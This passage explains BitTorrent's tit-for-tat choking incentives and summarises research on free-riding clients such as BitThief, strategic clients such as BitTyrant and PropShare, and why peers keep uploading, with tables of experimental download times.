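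Forgiveness between any two particular clients is slow. Suppose two clients, each with 50 neighbours, have choked each other. If a client picks its trials at random from the 47 neighbours without a regular slot, it takes an average of 47 trials, or about 24 minutes, to reach a given neighbour. Either client can restart the exchange, so they wait about 12 minutes on average, and both can trade with others in the meantime.

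The donation game fits poorly in other ways. Uploading is a matter of degree, and a client rewards neighbours according to how their speeds compare, so it may drop one that has cooperated steadily. Choking a neighbour also saves the client nothing, because the client gives the slot to another neighbour. Whether to give up bandwidth to help others is mainly up to the user, who can set an upload limit or close the program.

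The exchange also ends once a peer finishes downloading, because it needs nothing more from its neighbours. A one-hour download contains 360 ten-second rounds, which leaves plenty of time for retaliation before then. But even during the download, two peers can trade only if each has pieces that the other lacks. Clients therefore usually download the rarest pieces first, which helps them keep something to offer.

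### When uploading pays

In *Clustering and Sharing Incentives in BitTorrent Systems*, Legout, Liogkas and colleagues (2007) tested whether the rule rewards peers that upload more. They ran private swarms with one seed and 40 downloaders, whose upload limits were 20, 50 or 200 kilobytes per second (KB/s). They set no download limits.

Peers mostly uploaded to others of similar speed. The seed took about 650 seconds to send out one full copy of the file. Fast peers finished soon after that, while slow peers took much longer. These clusters formed because clients kept replacing slower partners with faster ones, whereas cooperators in evolutionary models cluster because agents copy their neighbours. *Stratification in P2P Networks* gives a mathematical proof that this kind of exchange brings together peers with similar bandwidth.

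The reward for uploading disappeared when the seed was slow. With a seed limited to 100 KB/s instead of 200, clusters no longer formed and all peers finished at around the same time, however much they had uploaded. Fast peers had already passed on the few pieces available, so their extra capacity did little to attract partners.

Every client in these swarms used the same choking rule. The experiment therefore shows that uploading more can benefit a client under that rule, but it doesn't show how much people would upload without the rule.

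### Clients that never upload

Peers can download from the trial slots and the seeds without uploading anything in return. *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (Locher, Moore and colleagues, 2006) describes BitThief, a client built to exploit this, which downloaded entire files without uploading any real data.

One of BitThief's creators outlined how it worked in a talk, *On Thieves and Terrorists in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Schmid, 2007). BitThief kept asking the tracker for more peers and connected to as many as it could. It downloaded quickly in swarms with many seeds or a single slow seed, but not in swarms with a single fast seed, where downloaders filled their regular slots with partners that uploaded. A slow seed thus weakened both the reward for uploading and the penalty for free riding.

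Some file-sharing communities banned members who uploaded too little, but they relied on each client's own reports. The BitThief client falsely reported uploading 1.4 times as much as it had downloaded. It then downloaded about four times as fast as in another network where it had a similar number of connections. A reputation based on unverified reports was easier to fake than the upload speeds that neighbours measured themselves.

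A rough calculation shows why extra connections help a free rider. If each peer has one trial slot and 50 neighbours, a free rider with 50 connections receives data through about one trial slot at any time, while one with 250 connections receives it through about five. Ordinary clients receive data through an average of four slots, counting trial slots, because each client provides four. A lone free rider with enough connections can therefore do better than a client that uploads.

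In *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, Sirivianos, Park and colleagues tested this approach in swarms of about 300 downloaders. All clients could download at up to 30 KB/s. Those that followed the protocol could also upload at up to 30 KB/s, and they stayed to upload after finishing their downloads.

| Share of free riders | Free riders' average download time | Other clients' average download time |
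|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 seconds |
| 10% | 823 seconds | 872 seconds |
| 40% | 1,299 seconds | 1,290 seconds |
| 60% | 1,720 seconds | 1,581 seconds |

Free riders did better when they were rare and worse when they were common. If users cared only about speed, these results would suggest a stable mixture with about 40% free riders, in which everyone's download takes about 75% longer than in a swarm without free riders. In a one-shot donation game, by contrast, defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating. Users who also want to save their upload capacity might free ride even when it makes their downloads slightly slower.

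Retaliation gave the other clients only modest protection. When 60% of clients were free riders, the others clustered together and finished 8% sooner than the free riders, but they still took more than twice as long as in a swarm where everyone uploaded.

Sirivianos and colleagues also compared a free-riding client with an ordinary one in 15 public swarms, once in each. The free rider downloaded faster in 12 of them. Legout and colleagues had argued that free riders typically download more slowly than if they followed the protocol, but this apparently isn't always true of a client that connects to far more peers than usual.

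Jun and Ahamad found that removing the trial slots punished free riders more heavily but increased the average download time, according to *BitTorrent is an Auction* (Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, 2008). Newcomers with nothing to trade need someone to give first. In the model of *Rarest-First with Probabilistic-Mode-Suppression* (2022), trial uploads keep a swarm stable regardless of how generous its peers otherwise are. Without such trials, the proof requires every peer to give without return at least some minimum fraction of the time.

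### Clients that give as little as they can

A more subtle strategy is to upload just enough to keep a neighbour's slot. Piatek and colleagues estimated that if a client giving each neighbour 100 KB/s cut this to 15 KB/s, its chance of getting anything back would fall by only 1%. A further cut to 10 KB/s would reduce the chance by roughly 40%.

A client called BitTyrant estimates how much it must upload to each neighbour to get data back, and how much it would receive. It ranks neighbours by the ratio of what it would receive to what it must give, then uploads to the best ones until it runs out of capacity. If a neighbour sends data back for three rounds in a row, BitTyrant gives it 10% less, and if the neighbour sends nothing back, BitTyrant offers 20% more.

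Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant alongside Azureus, then the most popular client, in 114 live swarms. BitTyrant finished 1.72 times as fast in the median case and at least twice as fast in a quarter of the swarms. Both clients had an upload limit of 128 KB/s, so BitTyrant gained mainly by choosing better where to send its data.

The researchers then ran BitTyrant on all 350 computers in a test swarm. Downloads were faster than with the ordinary client as long as everyone still uploaded at full capacity. But BitTyrant can detect when uploading more no longer speeds up its own download, and a selfish user could withhold the excess. When fast peers did this by limiting their uploads to 100 KB/s, a slow peer needed an average of 733 seconds to download the file, compared with 314 for a lone BitTyrant user in an ordinary swarm. For a peer with 100 KB/s of upload capacity, the corresponding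 times were 190 and 108 seconds.

Ordinary BitTorrent thus depends heavily on fast peers giving more than they need to. Piatek and colleagues conclude that tit-for-tat discourages free riding but explains little of the system's performance.

### Tit-for-tat or an auction?

Levin and colleagues argue that BitTorrent doesn't use tit-for-tat. In their account, each client repeatedly auctions its upload capacity, and neighbours bid by uploading to it. The client then divides its capacity equally among the three highest bidders and one randomly chosen neighbour.

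Suppose a client can upload 120 KB/s, and four neighbours are uploading to it at different speeds. The table compares how much each gets back (in KB/s) under three rules, ignoring the trial slot.

| Neighbour uploads | Auction | Exact matching | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 48 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 |

In the auction, the first neighbour could cut its upload from 40 to 11 and still receive 30. The best reply to BitTorrent's rule is to upload just enough to rank third, which is what BitTyrant tries to do. This differs from ordinary tit-for-tat, where the best reply in a long enough game is to cooperate every time.

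The auction account explains these incentives better, especially why a larger contribution often brings no extra reward. But the bids are past uploads, and clients still respond to how each neighbour has treated them. In the terms used for other networks, this is direct reciprocity with competition among partners. The competition determines how much a peer must give, so where few others upload, even a small contribution can win a slot.

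Levin and colleagues proposed proportional shares as a remedy. The first neighbour would then lose by cutting its upload to 11, because its return would fall from 48 to about 19. Their client, PropShare, outperformed ordinary BitTorrent in 20 of 21 live swarms. They also tested how a single client performed in a swarm where everyone else used either BitTyrant or PropShare.

| Single client | All others use BitTyrant | All others use PropShare |
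|---|---|---|
| BitTyrant | 87 seconds | 109 seconds |
| PropShare | 71 seconds | 107 seconds |

These averages are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with BitTyrant as the cooperative choice, although the gap between 107 and 109 seconds is well within the variation between runs. A swarm of BitTyrant clients is faster than a swarm of PropShare clients, yet a single user in the BitTyrant swarm gains by switching to PropShare. BitTyrant can be the cooperative choice because its clients recognise one another and gradually raise their upload rates instead of cutting them. Levin and colleagues attribute the good performance of all-BitTyrant swarms to this mode, and warn that other clients might be able to exploit it.

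### Why people kept uploading

Reciprocity can't explain why peers upload after they finish. Cohen noted that many users stopped immediately, but the standard client kept uploading until the user closed its window, often on returning to the computer. *Building Better Incentives for Robustness in BitTorrent* (Nielson, Spare and Wallach, 2011) proposed extending the game across downloads. Clients would have lasting identities, and seeds would favour peers that had seeded for them in earlier swarms. In simulations with 2,000 clients, rewarded peers downloaded up to 50% faster than unrewarded ones, but the scheme works only if the same peers keep meeting.

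Default settings also explain much of the cooperation during downloads. Piatek and colleagues found that three programs accounted for 82% of the clients they observed, so a few developers had in effect chosen the strategy for most of the network. The researchers concluded that BitTorrent worked well because "most people use client software as-is". Few people seem to have adopted BitThief, even though it was free and often fast; Schmid reported about 100 internet addresses a day using it in 2007.

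BitTorrent shows that a simple local rule can coordinate exchange among huge numbers of strangers. Clients need at most about a minute of memory, and they work without a map of the network or a central authority to enforce cooperation. It's much harder to tell how much cooperation the rule adds, because there was no comparable network of BitTorrent users whose clients ignored what their neighbours gave. Gnutella, an earlier file-sharing network, is a rough comparison. Sirivianos and colleagues cite a study in which 85% of its peers shared no files. But Gnutella users had to choose to share files, whereas BitTorrent clients upload automatically while they download, so the difference could come from this default as well as from reciprocity.

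Hales and Patarin offered another explanation in 2005, which Piatek and colleagues summarise. They argued that swarms with many generous peers survive while selfish swarms die out. Cooperation could then remain common across the network even if retaliation within each swarm did little to sustain it.
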